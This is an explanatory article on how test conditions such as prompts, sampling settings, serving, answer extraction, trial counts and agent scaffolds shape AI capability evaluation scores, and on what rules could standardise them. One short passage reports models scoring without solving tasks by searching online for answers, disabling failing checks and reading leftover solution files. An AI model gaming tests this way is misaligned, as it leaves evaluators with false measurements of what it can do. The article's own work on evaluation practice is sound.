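# Prescribed test conditions and elicitation settings for AI capability evaluations

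## Test conditions and the claims a score can support

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, such as solve mathematics problems or break into a computer network. Developers, government institutes and independent testers run these evaluations and report the results as scores. A score depends on both the model and the *test conditions*, which are everything about how an evaluation is run, apart from the model and the test items, that can change the score. Test conditions include how testers word the questions, how long they let the model work, what software they put around it and how they mark its answers. *Elicitation* is the work testers do after a model's training to bring out what it can do, using prompts, tools, extra computing power or further training.

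The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, issued voluntary draft guidance on running such tests in January 2026. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

*Capability evaluations are not on track*, an early 2025 call for research proposals from Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy), describes "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to take a stated action, such as pausing the training of more powerful models, if its system reaches a certain capability threshold. If changing the prompt can move a score across the threshold, whoever picks the prompt has some control over whether the promise takes effect. This raises the question of whether binding rules should set minimum conditions for these tests.

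Most of the models discussed here are *language models*, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They answer a request by producing text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. A *benchmark* is a set of test items with a way of scoring them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In its example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. An *agent* is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can use tools such as a web browser, see what happened and decide on its next step. That software is called the *scaffold*, or in some sources the harness.

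### One test item, from prompt to score

Take a single GSM8K item, a word problem whose correct answer is 18.

The tester first turns the problem into a prompt by choosing a template, which may ask the model to think step by step or answer in a set format, and deciding whether to put solved examples in front. There is no agreed way to do this. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four popular code libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and finds four different templates. The effect on scores is sometimes small. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the sampling settings for one recent open model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference too small to distinguish from noise with 198 questions. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found a large effect after giving a small open model the same five solved examples in five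 different orders, ahead of 1,000 questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. The book is self-published and the result covers only one model and five orders, so it shows how large the effect can get but not how large it usually is.

Sampling settings can also change the score. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. The four libraries in Epoch AI's comparison have default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The tester also has to choose a company or machine to run the model, and that choice can change the score too.

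Our word problem needs no tools, though a tester could supply a calculator. For agents, the choice of tools and scaffold often matters most. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, switching the scaffold alone changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

A run needs a limit on tokens, time or attempts. A limit that is too tight cuts the model off before it reaches an answer. In Verma's runs on GSM8K, the same model scored 0.08% with a cap of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a cap of 1,024.

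After the model responds, a scoring program must find the answer in the text. The answer may be written as "18", "$18" or "18.0", and more text may follow it. Verma scored the same fixed set of responses to all 1,319 GSM8K test items with three different extraction rules. Taking the last number in the response gave a score of 90.37%. Taking only the number after a set marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked first for phrases like "final answer" or for an equals sign, gave 54.59% because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

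The last step is aggregation, which turns results on single items into one figure. Testers often have the model attempt each item several times. They can report the mean, take a majority vote, or use *pass@k*, which counts an item as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Suppose a model solves every item exactly once in five attempts. Its mean accuracy is 20% and its pass@5 is 100%. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells testers to choose an aggregation method that fits what they mean to measure, and to document it. The Network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, brings together nine countries and the European Union. It published this guidance for independent testers in July 2026.

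### What a score belongs to

These steps make it hard to treat a score as a property of the model alone. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a benchmark score as a noisy aggregate that mixes the model's ability with the effects of the prompt template, decoding strategy, extraction rule and scoring protocol. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes the test subject by both its identity (name, version, architecture) and its operational context (means of access, settings, tools, budget), so a score applies to the two together.

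An older case shows what goes wrong when a score is reported without its test conditions. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024. Epoch AI ran the same model on the same benchmark sixteen times and got a mean of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to evaluation settings but could not say which ones, because people who run benchmarks often don't report the prompt and the temperature. The two figures could both be correct, since each was the model's score under some set of conditions, but readers knew too little about those conditions to use either with confidence. In its account of benchmarking, which covers later models, Epoch AI reports that developers' GPQA-Diamond scores match independent runs.

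It also follows that a success is stronger evidence than a failure. A success shows that the model can solve the problem under those conditions, and no later failure changes that. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the conditions kept the ability from showing. Verma reports that Qwen3-14B scored 21.1% on MMLU in one configuration, roughly what guessing would give. The scoring program had looked for the answer letter at the first position of the response, where it did not reliably appear with that prompt template. When the model wrote out its answer and a program then read the letter from the text, the score was 77.2%. Someone who saw only the first score would conclude that the model had almost no knowledge of the subjects tested. This kind of error is usually called *under-elicitation*, meaning that the model scored below what it could reach because the testers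 did too little to bring the ability out.

This asymmetry needs two qualifications. The first is that the success has to be real. The Network lists ways in which models have scored without solving the task, such as searching online for the answers, disabling the checks that their code fails, and finding solution files left in the test environment. A lucky guess on a multiple-choice item is a milder case of the same problem.

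What a score can support also depends on how closely the test resembles the harm people worry about. Coefficient Giving points out that Cybench, a set of computer-security exercises, measures a precursor of catastrophic cyber capability and does not directly test whether a model can discover the most valuable unknown software flaws. A model might do well on it and still be unable to cause a catastrophe. When a task is easier than the real harm, failure after a serious effort is reassuring, but success is weak evidence of danger. Coefficient Giving therefore asked for tests hard enough to "rule in" a risk as well as rule it out. This asymmetry is the reverse of the one that arises when test conditions may keep a model from showing its ability, and both can apply to the same test.

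A failure is still evidence that the ability is absent. That evidence is weak after one attempt with a default prompt but much stronger after weeks of work on prompts, tools and budgets, provided that the testers say what they tried.

### Three claims and the conditions they need

People use scores to support at least three sorts of claim, and each asks for different conditions.

One claim a score can support is that model A is better than model B. A company choosing a supplier makes this claim, as does a researcher tracking progress from year to year. Testers hold the conditions equal because they want any difference in score to come from the models. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually enough for this purpose, and warns that customising the scaffold for each model makes direct comparison difficult and risks tuning to the test itself.

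Another claim is that a model stays below a danger threshold. This is a claim about a maximum, so a single success by a determined user would refute it. Testers therefore need the strongest performance they can get, rather than equal treatment. Coefficient Giving asks that evaluations establish "reliable upper bounds" on what agents can do within available budgets. Because no one can try every prompt and every tool, a claim of this kind is always relative to some level of effort. The sensible level depends on the *misuse actor*, the kind of person or group whose use of the model the testers want to anticipate. For example, a well-funded state agency would build a scaffold that a lone amateur would not.

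The remaining claim is that the model will perform at a certain level in ordinary use, which requires test conditions that resemble that use. The Network gives the example of a customer-facing application, where prompt format, interaction style and task difficulty should approximate what real customers bring. Benchmarks often don't resemble ordinary use. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than one in ten of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability scale, includes the caveat that its estimates may not represent real-world ability, partly because the prompt, scaffold and computing budget in a test often differ from those in products. Ordinary use also calls for reliability. An agent that succeeds once in five attempts clearly has the ability, but few customers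 would want it. This is one reason researchers presented findings on agent reliability to NIST in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

In deciding how strictly to standardise a test, the Network separates the scoring of outputs from their generation. Scoring should always use the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model, so that a difference in scores reflects a difference in outputs and not in the marking. How far to standardise generation, which includes the prompt format and the sampling settings, depends on what the testers want to learn. To see how different models respond to one particular prompt, they should hold that prompt constant. To find out what a model is capable of, they should look for the conditions that bring out its best performance, since testers learn little about what a model could do from a prompt that suits it badly.

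The table applies this distinction to the steps of an evaluation.

| Condition | Model A is better than model B | The model stays below a danger threshold | The model will perform at a given level in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and solved examples | Equal, after a check that the template works for both | At the limit: the best prompt found for this model | As in use: the product's own instructions and typical user requests |
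| Sampling settings | Equal | At the limit: the values that work best on practice items | As in use |
| Tools and scaffold | Equal: one standard scaffold | At the limit: the strongest that the misuse actor could obtain or build | As in use: the scaffold that ships with the product |
| Stopping rule | Equal | At the limit: as much as the misuse actor could afford | As in use: what users will pay and wait for |
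| Safeguards, such as trained refusals | Equal: on for both or off for both | At the limit: off, if the claim concerns underlying ability | As in use: on |
| Scoring | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Aggregation | Equal | At the limit: any success in several attempts | As in use: the mean, or the share of items solved every time |

Using identical settings does not guarantee the equal treatment that the entries reading "equal" call for. Verma repeated the comparison of MMLU scoring methods on other models. Scores from reading the first answer letter after a chat template differed from scores from letting the model write its answer by 56 points for Qwen3-14B, 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 points for Mistral-7B. A tester who applied the first-letter method to all three would have handicapped Qwen3-14B by 56 points despite using the same settings. A comparison therefore needs a check that the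 common method works for each model.

The Network's distinction between generating an output and scoring it is harder to apply in this case, because the template and the scoring method were each usable but did not work together. Because many templates include an instruction to end with a line in a fixed format to let a program find the answer, a decision about generation is often also a decision about scoring. The distinction is still useful for deciding what to standardise. In practice, though, "always comparable" has to mean that the testers have checked the scoring on each model's actual output, and the Network does ask them to validate automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample.

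As the table shows, one run will rarely support all three claims. A score from a plain standard scaffold is useful for ranking, but it is weak evidence about a danger threshold, because a better scaffold might have added ten points. It is also weak evidence about a product that ships with its own scaffold. Much of the trouble with published scores comes from readers who use a score produced for one of these purposes as evidence for another.

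### Validity and reproducibility

Four terms from the study of measurement help to say exactly what has gone wrong when a score misleads.

*Internal validity*, as in experimental science, is the degree to which a result has the cause that the testers give for it. An evaluation lacks internal validity if, for example, the testers attribute a low score to a lack of knowledge when a badly placed answer letter caused it.

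*External validity* is the degree to which results under test conditions carry over to real-world conditions. A score from short, tidy questions may be sound for questions of that kind and still predict little about how well an assistant handles long, muddled ones.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as a quantity, such as mathematical reasoning, that can't be measured directly the way height can. Evidence for construct validity comes partly from comparing results across tests. Tests of mathematical reasoning should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of something else (discriminant validity). Construct validity depends mostly on the choice of items, but test conditions can damage it too. In the review by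 Bean and colleagues, 21.1% of benchmarks required a structured output format. Producing that format can be difficult in itself, so a score meant to measure reasoning can partly reflect formatting ability.

*Reproducibility* is the degree to which someone who repeats the evaluation gets the same result. Verma distinguishes three standards that people confuse: byte-identical text, the same outcome on each task, and the same overall statistics. A regulator checking a reported score will usually need only the last. A reproducible score can still be invalid. With a cap of eight tokens, for example, the GSM8K score would be near zero on every repetition but would not accurately measure mathematical ability. The Network notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

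### Four forms of rule

A rule-maker who wants to secure these qualities can write a requirement in several ways. A *fixed condition* sets the same value for every test, such as a cap of exactly 1,024 tokens in the GSM8K test. A *floor* sets a minimum value, so a floor of 1,024 tokens would let testers allow 4,096 but not 256. An *adequacy criterion* tests whether the conditions were sufficient. For example, Verma advises raising the cap until hardly any responses reach it and the score is within a set tolerance of its plateau. A *disclosure rule* requires testers to state and justify the conditions, whatever they were, as the Network asks them to do for temperature and the other sampling settings.

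## Setting sampling and serving conditions

A rule can easily fix the temperature, since it is a single number, but this achieves less than a rule-maker might expect. The same temperature suits some models better than others, and a model's output can vary even when its settings stay the same.

### How a model picks its next token

At each step, the model gives each token i in its vocabulary a score, z_i. The software turns these scores into probabilities p_i proportional to exp(z_i/T), where T is the temperature.

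If three tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials at T = 1 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. At T = 0.5 every score doubles before the software takes the exponential, and the probabilities become 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the leading token more likely. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score, a method called *greedy decoding*.

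Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. *Top-k* keeps the k most likely tokens. *Top-p* keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to total 100%. With top-k set to 2, the example at T = 1 becomes 73.1% and 26.9%. With top-p set to 0.95, all three tokens remain at T = 1, because the first two total only 91.0%. If the software applies temperature before top-p, the first two total 98.4% at T = 0.5 and the third is removed. A rule that fixed temperature but not top-p would therefore leave testers some control over the draw. The draw also depends on a *seed*, the starting number for the random-number generator.

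*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these settings matter in mathematics. It tested nine open models, with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on the competition sets AIME'24 (30 problems) and AMC'23 (40 problems) and on the larger MATH500. Moving the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 changed average accuracy by up to 15%, and varying top-p changed it by up to 8%. Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but more variation between runs, so requiring temperature zero would have lowered these models' accuracy. These were small models from early 2025, and the size of the effect may not carry over to today's strongest systems.

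### Why output varies at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the same prompt ought to give the same text every time. In practice it often doesn't.

This happens because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example: adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 returns 0, but subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 returns 0.1. A language model computes very long sums for every token. A server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, and fast code orders its additions differently for different batch sizes, so the rounding errors in one customer's answer depend on how busy the server is. These errors are usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they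 can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token.

The laboratory asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When the laboratory switched to code that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the fastest version of that code took 42 seconds, compared with 26 seconds normally. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in SGLang, a widely used program for running models, with an average slowdown of about 34%. The mode also accepts a seed for each request,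 which makes sampling repeatable above temperature zero. Only the server's operator can turn on such a mode.

Sources disagree about the cause of this variation. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes the variation it found in open models to processor routines whose result depends on which parallel core finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab argues that ordinary text generation doesn't use such routines, and *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) supports that view. In its tests on a 1.1-billion-parameter model, repeated runs in one number format matched exactly, whether or not the software's determinism switches were on. Runs in two different 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, agreed only 41% of the time. Fixing the seed has no effect at temperature zero, so a tester who wants identical text has to hold the batch size, hardware and number format constant.

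Serving conditions can change the score as well as the text. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters under greedy decoding in twelve configurations, which combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. For one reasoning model in BF16, accuracy on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve. In FP32, a 32-bit format, the standard deviation was zero. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so nine points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points. The two models that don't write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on AIME'24. The problem is therefore serious for a single run on a small test but minor on a large one. Requiring FP32 would roughly double memory use and running time.

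### What a provider can change

Most testers reach a model through a company's servers, and the model's name does not specify how those servers run it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) defines a hosted model by its version, provider, interface, context policy, price, speed, reliability and the time of measurement. Several of these can affect a score. The context length is the most text the model can take in at once, and a provider that sets it low may cut off a long task. The chat template is the layout and markers that separate the user's text from the model's own. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that leaving it out consistently lowered the scores of models trained to follow instructions. A provider may also *quantize* the model, or store its numbers in fewer bits, to save memory.

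In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) audited 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. An endpoint is a model as served by one provider. He asked each endpoint 96 questions, such as "Name a color", four times each and compared the one-word answers with the typical answers of 94 known models. Of the 96 endpoints, 92 matched the model they were listed as. One listed as Llama 4 Maverick was serving Gemma 4, a different developer's model.

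Outright substitution was therefore rare, but subtler differences were common. DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned before answering on at least 99% of calls at 11 of its 15 endpoints, on no calls at three, and on 38% at the last. Nineteen of 95 endpoints billed for more input than other providers of the same model did for the same message, which suggests added text or a different chat template. A one-line question to Grok 4.7 was billed as 1,247 input tokens, compared with 12 for GPT-4o. Parikh could not see the extra text or tell whether the developer or OpenRouter had added it. His method checks which model an endpoint most resembles, so an endpoint can pass while serving a somewhat degraded version. An earlier audit he reviews used a stricter test and found that outputs from 11 of 31 Llama endpoints differed from those of Meta's own weights.

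The evidence on quantization is mixed. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes 8-bit versions as near-lossless, but using 4-bit numbers in one part of the 8-billion-parameter model produced token scores that were not valid numbers. *HindsightBench* (2026) compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of Qwen3.6-27B with an 8-bit reference on three behavioural measurements. The 4-bit version passed a preset stability check on all three, while the 16-bit version, which had lost the least information, failed on one. Requiring a minimum number of bits would therefore not guarantee that two laboratories get the same result, and *HindsightBench* concludes that testers must fix and report the format.

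Testers can't always confirm how a model is served. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing models, reports that some providers may serve lower-precision versions without saying so. For closed models, the site's operators could not verify whether an answer came from the model alone or also from routing, tools or other processing.

### Error bars, trials and items

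To judge whether any of these differences matters, an evaluator must estimate how much a score would vary by chance. If a model passes a share p of n items, with one attempt at each, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). For 60% on 100 items that is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the result is 60% plus or minus about 10 points.

*Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026), a review of quantized models, found that many published accuracy losses were smaller than the sampling noise of the benchmarks that measured them. A "near-lossless" result can therefore mean only that the test was too small to show a loss. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking for degraded serving by running the model on an exploratory set of 2 to 5 items and investigating if the results differ substantially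 from published scores. This check has the same limitation. With 5 items and a true pass rate of 60%, the confidence interval is roughly plus or minus 43 points, so the check will catch a broken template but not a mild loss of ability. It also can't be used to verify a developer's published score, because it takes that score as the reference.

Testers can reduce the error in a score by running more attempts per item or by adding items. Scores vary by chance because the model may pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next, and because the test could have included different items. With k attempts at each of n items, the variance of the mean score is B/n + W/(nk), where B is the variance between the items' true pass rates and W is the average variance between attempts at the same item. More attempts per item shrink only the second term.

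Suppose the pass rate is 60%, B is 0.16 and W is 0.08. The table gives 95% intervals in percentage points.

| Design | Total attempts | Error for these particular items | Error for all items of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 1 attempt each | 100 | ±5.5 | ±9.6 |
| 100 items, 10 attempts each | 1,000 | ±1.8 | ±8.0 |
| 1,000 items, 1 attempt each | 1,000 | ±1.8 | ±3.0 |

Running ten attempts per item gives a quite precise score on these 100 items but barely reduces the error in generalizing beyond them. That error would still be ±7.8 points with unlimited attempts.

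The last two columns follow a distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3). *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on the larger population of similar questions. Testers often report one number without saying which they mean. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the usual formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but overly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a claim that one model "beats" another may depend on which measure is used.

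AI 800-3 also applies *generalized linear mixed models*, a standard statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. Keller and colleagues tried it on 22 models and three benchmarks. It gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, but required more assumptions about the data. It also separates the two kinds of variance. Models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on questions about logical validity, but they were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same table question. Testers could use this information to decide where extra trials are worthwhile.

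A minimum number of trials is a better candidate for a rule than a fixed seed, because scores can vary widely between seeds. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 seeds each, scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on the two small tests. They recommend at least ten runs on such tests. Most of the gains that other researchers had claimed from extra reinforcement learning (training by reward) on one small model were no longer significant with repeated runs. Yuan and colleagues likewise recommend several runs above temperature zero for testers with enough computing power, and FP32 for anyone who relies on a single greedy run.

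Averaging over runs does not remove differences between computer clusters, though. Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran the same models on five clusters, and one model's accuracy on AIME'24 varied by up to 8% even after averaging over seeds. Results can differ between machines even when repeated runs on one machine agree closely.

Developers have not settled on a number of trials either. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* reports that Anthropic switched between averaging its GPQA scores over 5 trials and over 10.

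### One common temperature or the developer's own

A rule that sets one temperature for all models is easy to write and check, and it stops testers from trying several values and reporting only the best result. But the same temperature suits some models better than others. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning temperature and top-p for each model, then keeping them fixed across tasks. They found less orderly practice among 21 open reasoning models, with reported temperatures ranging from 0 to 0.7 and the number of runs from 1 to 64.

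The developer's recommended settings are a reasonable compromise for ranking models. They are public before the test, they involve no tuning by the tester, and many users will get them. Epoch AI runs each model at the default temperature of its interface. A developer could choose a default that raises its benchmark scores, but its customers would then get the same setting. Equal treatment would mean that testers choose the value in the same way for every model, even if the values differ.

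Testing at default sampling settings is not enough to support a claim about a danger threshold, because someone misusing the model can change them. For claims about ordinary use, the settings should match the product's. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests with five seeds and compared single runs with the pooled verdict on whether the model refused. Single runs matched the pooled verdict 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. A tester who used only temperature 0 would get stable results and miss the inconsistency that users at temperature 1 would encounter.

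Some hosted interfaces for reasoning models let testers set the level of reasoning effort but not the temperature. A rule that demanded a specific temperature would make testing through these interfaces impossible, or lead testers to report a setting that never took effect. Testers can still run repeated trials, record the provider and date, and look for hidden changes, such as a swapped model or an added prompt. Parikh's whole audit took 36,918 calls and cost $7.20, so these checks are cheap. If a rule does need a particular temperature, it would have to require the developer to let testers set it, even if customers can't.

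## Choosing prompts and agent software

After choosing the sampling settings, testers still have to choose a prompt and, for an agent, the software it runs in, called a scaffold. A rule can't specify either choice with a single number, and a prompt or scaffold that suits one model can lower another's performance.

### How a correct answer becomes a recorded failure

Testers often open a prompt with a few solved problems, called *worked examples* or few-shot examples, to show the model what kind of answer they want. The model tends to copy their style, so if the examples give only a final number, it may skip the working it needs to solve a hard problem.

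Writing out its working, known as *step-by-step reasoning* or chain of thought, helps a model because it produces one token at a time and can build on what it has already written. This also makes scoring harder, because the answer comes at the end of a long text with many other numbers in it. *Reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, write out their working without being told to.

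The scoring program usually looks for the answer with a *regular expression*, a pattern of characters such as a letter in brackets, and may mark a correct answer wrong if it is in another form. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a scorer for mathematics problems in several languages that treated every full stop as a decimal point. Germans use a full stop to separate thousands, so this scorer would read a correct "1.000" (one thousand) as 1.

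These failures are much more common for some models and tests than for others. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a fixed pattern found no answer in 0.1% of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3's responses on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and in 25.2% of its responses on the harder GPQA. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) told models to put the final answer in a box, but could not extract an answer from 13.33% of one small Gemma model's English responses and 97.99% of its Korean ones.

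Some current models still lose points for formatting errors. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory procedures, gave a score of zero to any response in the wrong format. GLM 5.2 lost 12.1% of its 1,490 attempts to this rule and Kimi K3 lost 4.2%, while Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models lost none. Gemini 3.6 Flash had no formatting failures but refused 7.1% of requests, which also scored zero.

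Whether a badly formatted answer should count as wrong depends on the claim the evaluation is meant to support. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* counts it as wrong on the grounds that following a format in a given language is partly a language skill. That makes sense for a product in which another program reads the output, but little sense for a claim about a danger threshold, because a person misusing the model can still read a badly formatted answer.

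Testers can reduce these errors by having a second language model extract the answer from the first model's output. *LogicSkills* (2026) reports one clear error and one ambiguous case in a check of 100 such extractions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also tells testers to read transcripts of failed runs, because formatting errors are easy to see there but not in the average score.

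Other scoring choices can change a model's rank. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applied nine scoring schemes to multiple-choice tests. On MMLU, Claude Sonnet 4 ranked from 7th to 17th depending on the scheme, while GPT-5 always stayed in the top three.

### How much wording matters for current models

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues studied how paraphrasing and reformatting prompts affects language models. Their paper became a standard citation for the view that small changes in a prompt can greatly change a score. Other researchers reported similar effects and found that the ranking of models changed too.

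In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues argued that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. Where they could, they scored the results both by rigid rules and by a *judge*, a language model that decides whether each response matches the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's scores under the rigid rules ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point.

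The ranking of models also varied less between templates. Rank correlation is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Carefully written rigid rules can also work. On the mathematics set MATH, where the scoring program recognised equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 with either method.

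Wording may still matter despite this evidence. On the multiple-choice sets, the rigid method compared the probabilities the model gave each option instead of having it write an answer, so the two methods differed in more than the marking. On GPQA-Diamond, the correlation for the same four models was only 0.50 even with the judge. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 73% of questions overall and 52% on GPQA-Diamond. An average over many questions can therefore stay steady while individual answers change from right to wrong. This matters most for a test of dangerous capabilities with only a few tasks, where one changed answer could decide the result.

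Studies of newer models give mixed results. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) used 1,037 questions from the US law-school admission test to compare no special prompt, an expert persona and a constrained answer format. None of the eight models tested showed a significant difference. The frontier models scored 97% to 99%, so they had little room to change, but an 8-billion-parameter model showed no significant effect either.

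Open-ended tasks seem more sensitive to prompt wording. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores how novel a model's output is, tested six wordings of its prompt. The rank correlation between pairs of wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. One model's mean score was 5.16 with the original wording and as high as 7.97 with another. Better answer extraction would not remove this variation, because a novelty test has no single right answer for a scorer to miss.

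### One prompt, an average or the best prompt

Testers can give every model the same prompt, average each model's score over several prompts, or look for the best prompt for each model. This choice can affect which model scores highest. For example, with three prompts, a hypothetical Model A might do very well with one and poorly with the others, while Model B does about equally well with all three.

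| Protocol | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 for both | 82% | 74% | A |
| Prompt 2 for both | 61% | 73% | B |
| Prompt 3 for both | 64% | 75% | B |
| Average over the three prompts | 69% | 74% | B |
| Best prompt for each model | 82% | 75% | A |

The average score across prompts describes what users get when they word their requests in varied ways. The best-prompt score describes what someone can get by searching for a good prompt, so it suits claims about danger thresholds. The single-prompt score requires the least testing, but it depends on which prompt the tester happened to pick.

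In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) compared giving every model the same prompt with giving each model the best of several. They tested six models on seven benchmarks. The shared prompts were the standard ones from HELM, a widely used evaluation framework. The alternatives included an instruction to reason step by step and two programs that search automatically for better instructions or worked examples. Using each model's best prompt changed the ranking of the models on five of the seven benchmarks.

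Some of these changes are within the margin of error. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% with the common prompt and trailed by 78.4% to 80.6% with the best prompts, but each score has an error of 2 to 3 points. The change is much clearer on MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, where o3 Mini led by 34.0% to 21.0% with the common prompt, but the two models were nearly level with the best prompts, at 34.7% and 35.3%.

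Nearly all of the gain came from letting models write out their reasoning. Averaged over models and benchmarks, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 66.2% with step-by-step reasoning, and the automatic search added only another 0.1 points. The one reasoning model in the set, o3 Mini, gained the least from better prompts on average. For these models, which date from 2024 and 2025, a rule requiring testers to allow written reasoning would have captured most of the benefit of prompt tuning.

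Tuning a prompt can also lower a model's score. On MMLU-Pro, a search program given only 70 questions chose a prompt that scored 56.5% with Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 68.5% for plain step-by-step reasoning. Aali and colleagues kept their tuning questions separate from the test questions, as any tester who searches for a best prompt should.

For ranking models, averaging over a fixed set of prompts is probably the safest of the three protocols. It requires more runs than a single prompt, but the result doesn't depend on one lucky or unlucky wording. The best-prompt protocol can also rank models fairly if testers put the same effort into searching for each model's prompt. Otherwise the comparison partly measures that effort.

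### What a scaffold does

An agent's scaffold first sends the model a task description and a list of tools. It then runs each command the model outputs and returns the result, until the model signals that the task is finished or the agent reaches a limit.

The scaffold also manages memory. A long task can produce more text than the model can take in at once, so the scaffold may drop older messages or replace them with a summary, a step called *compaction*. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines one run in which compaction reduced 1,450 messages to three and about 834,000 tokens to 7,800. If a summary leaves out something important, the model may repeat work or lose track of a requirement.

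Testers also decide whether the agent can use the internet and what machine it runs on. Web access can make a task possible, but ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a series of reasoning benchmarks, does not enable web search because searches could leak its unpublished tasks. Li and colleagues used Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line problems, but left out the tasks that needed a particular high-end graphics processor. Connection faults can also be mistaken for a lack of ability. In one scaffold, errors from the model's provider cut off turns in 25 of Kimi K3's 62 runs, and these turns counted as failures.

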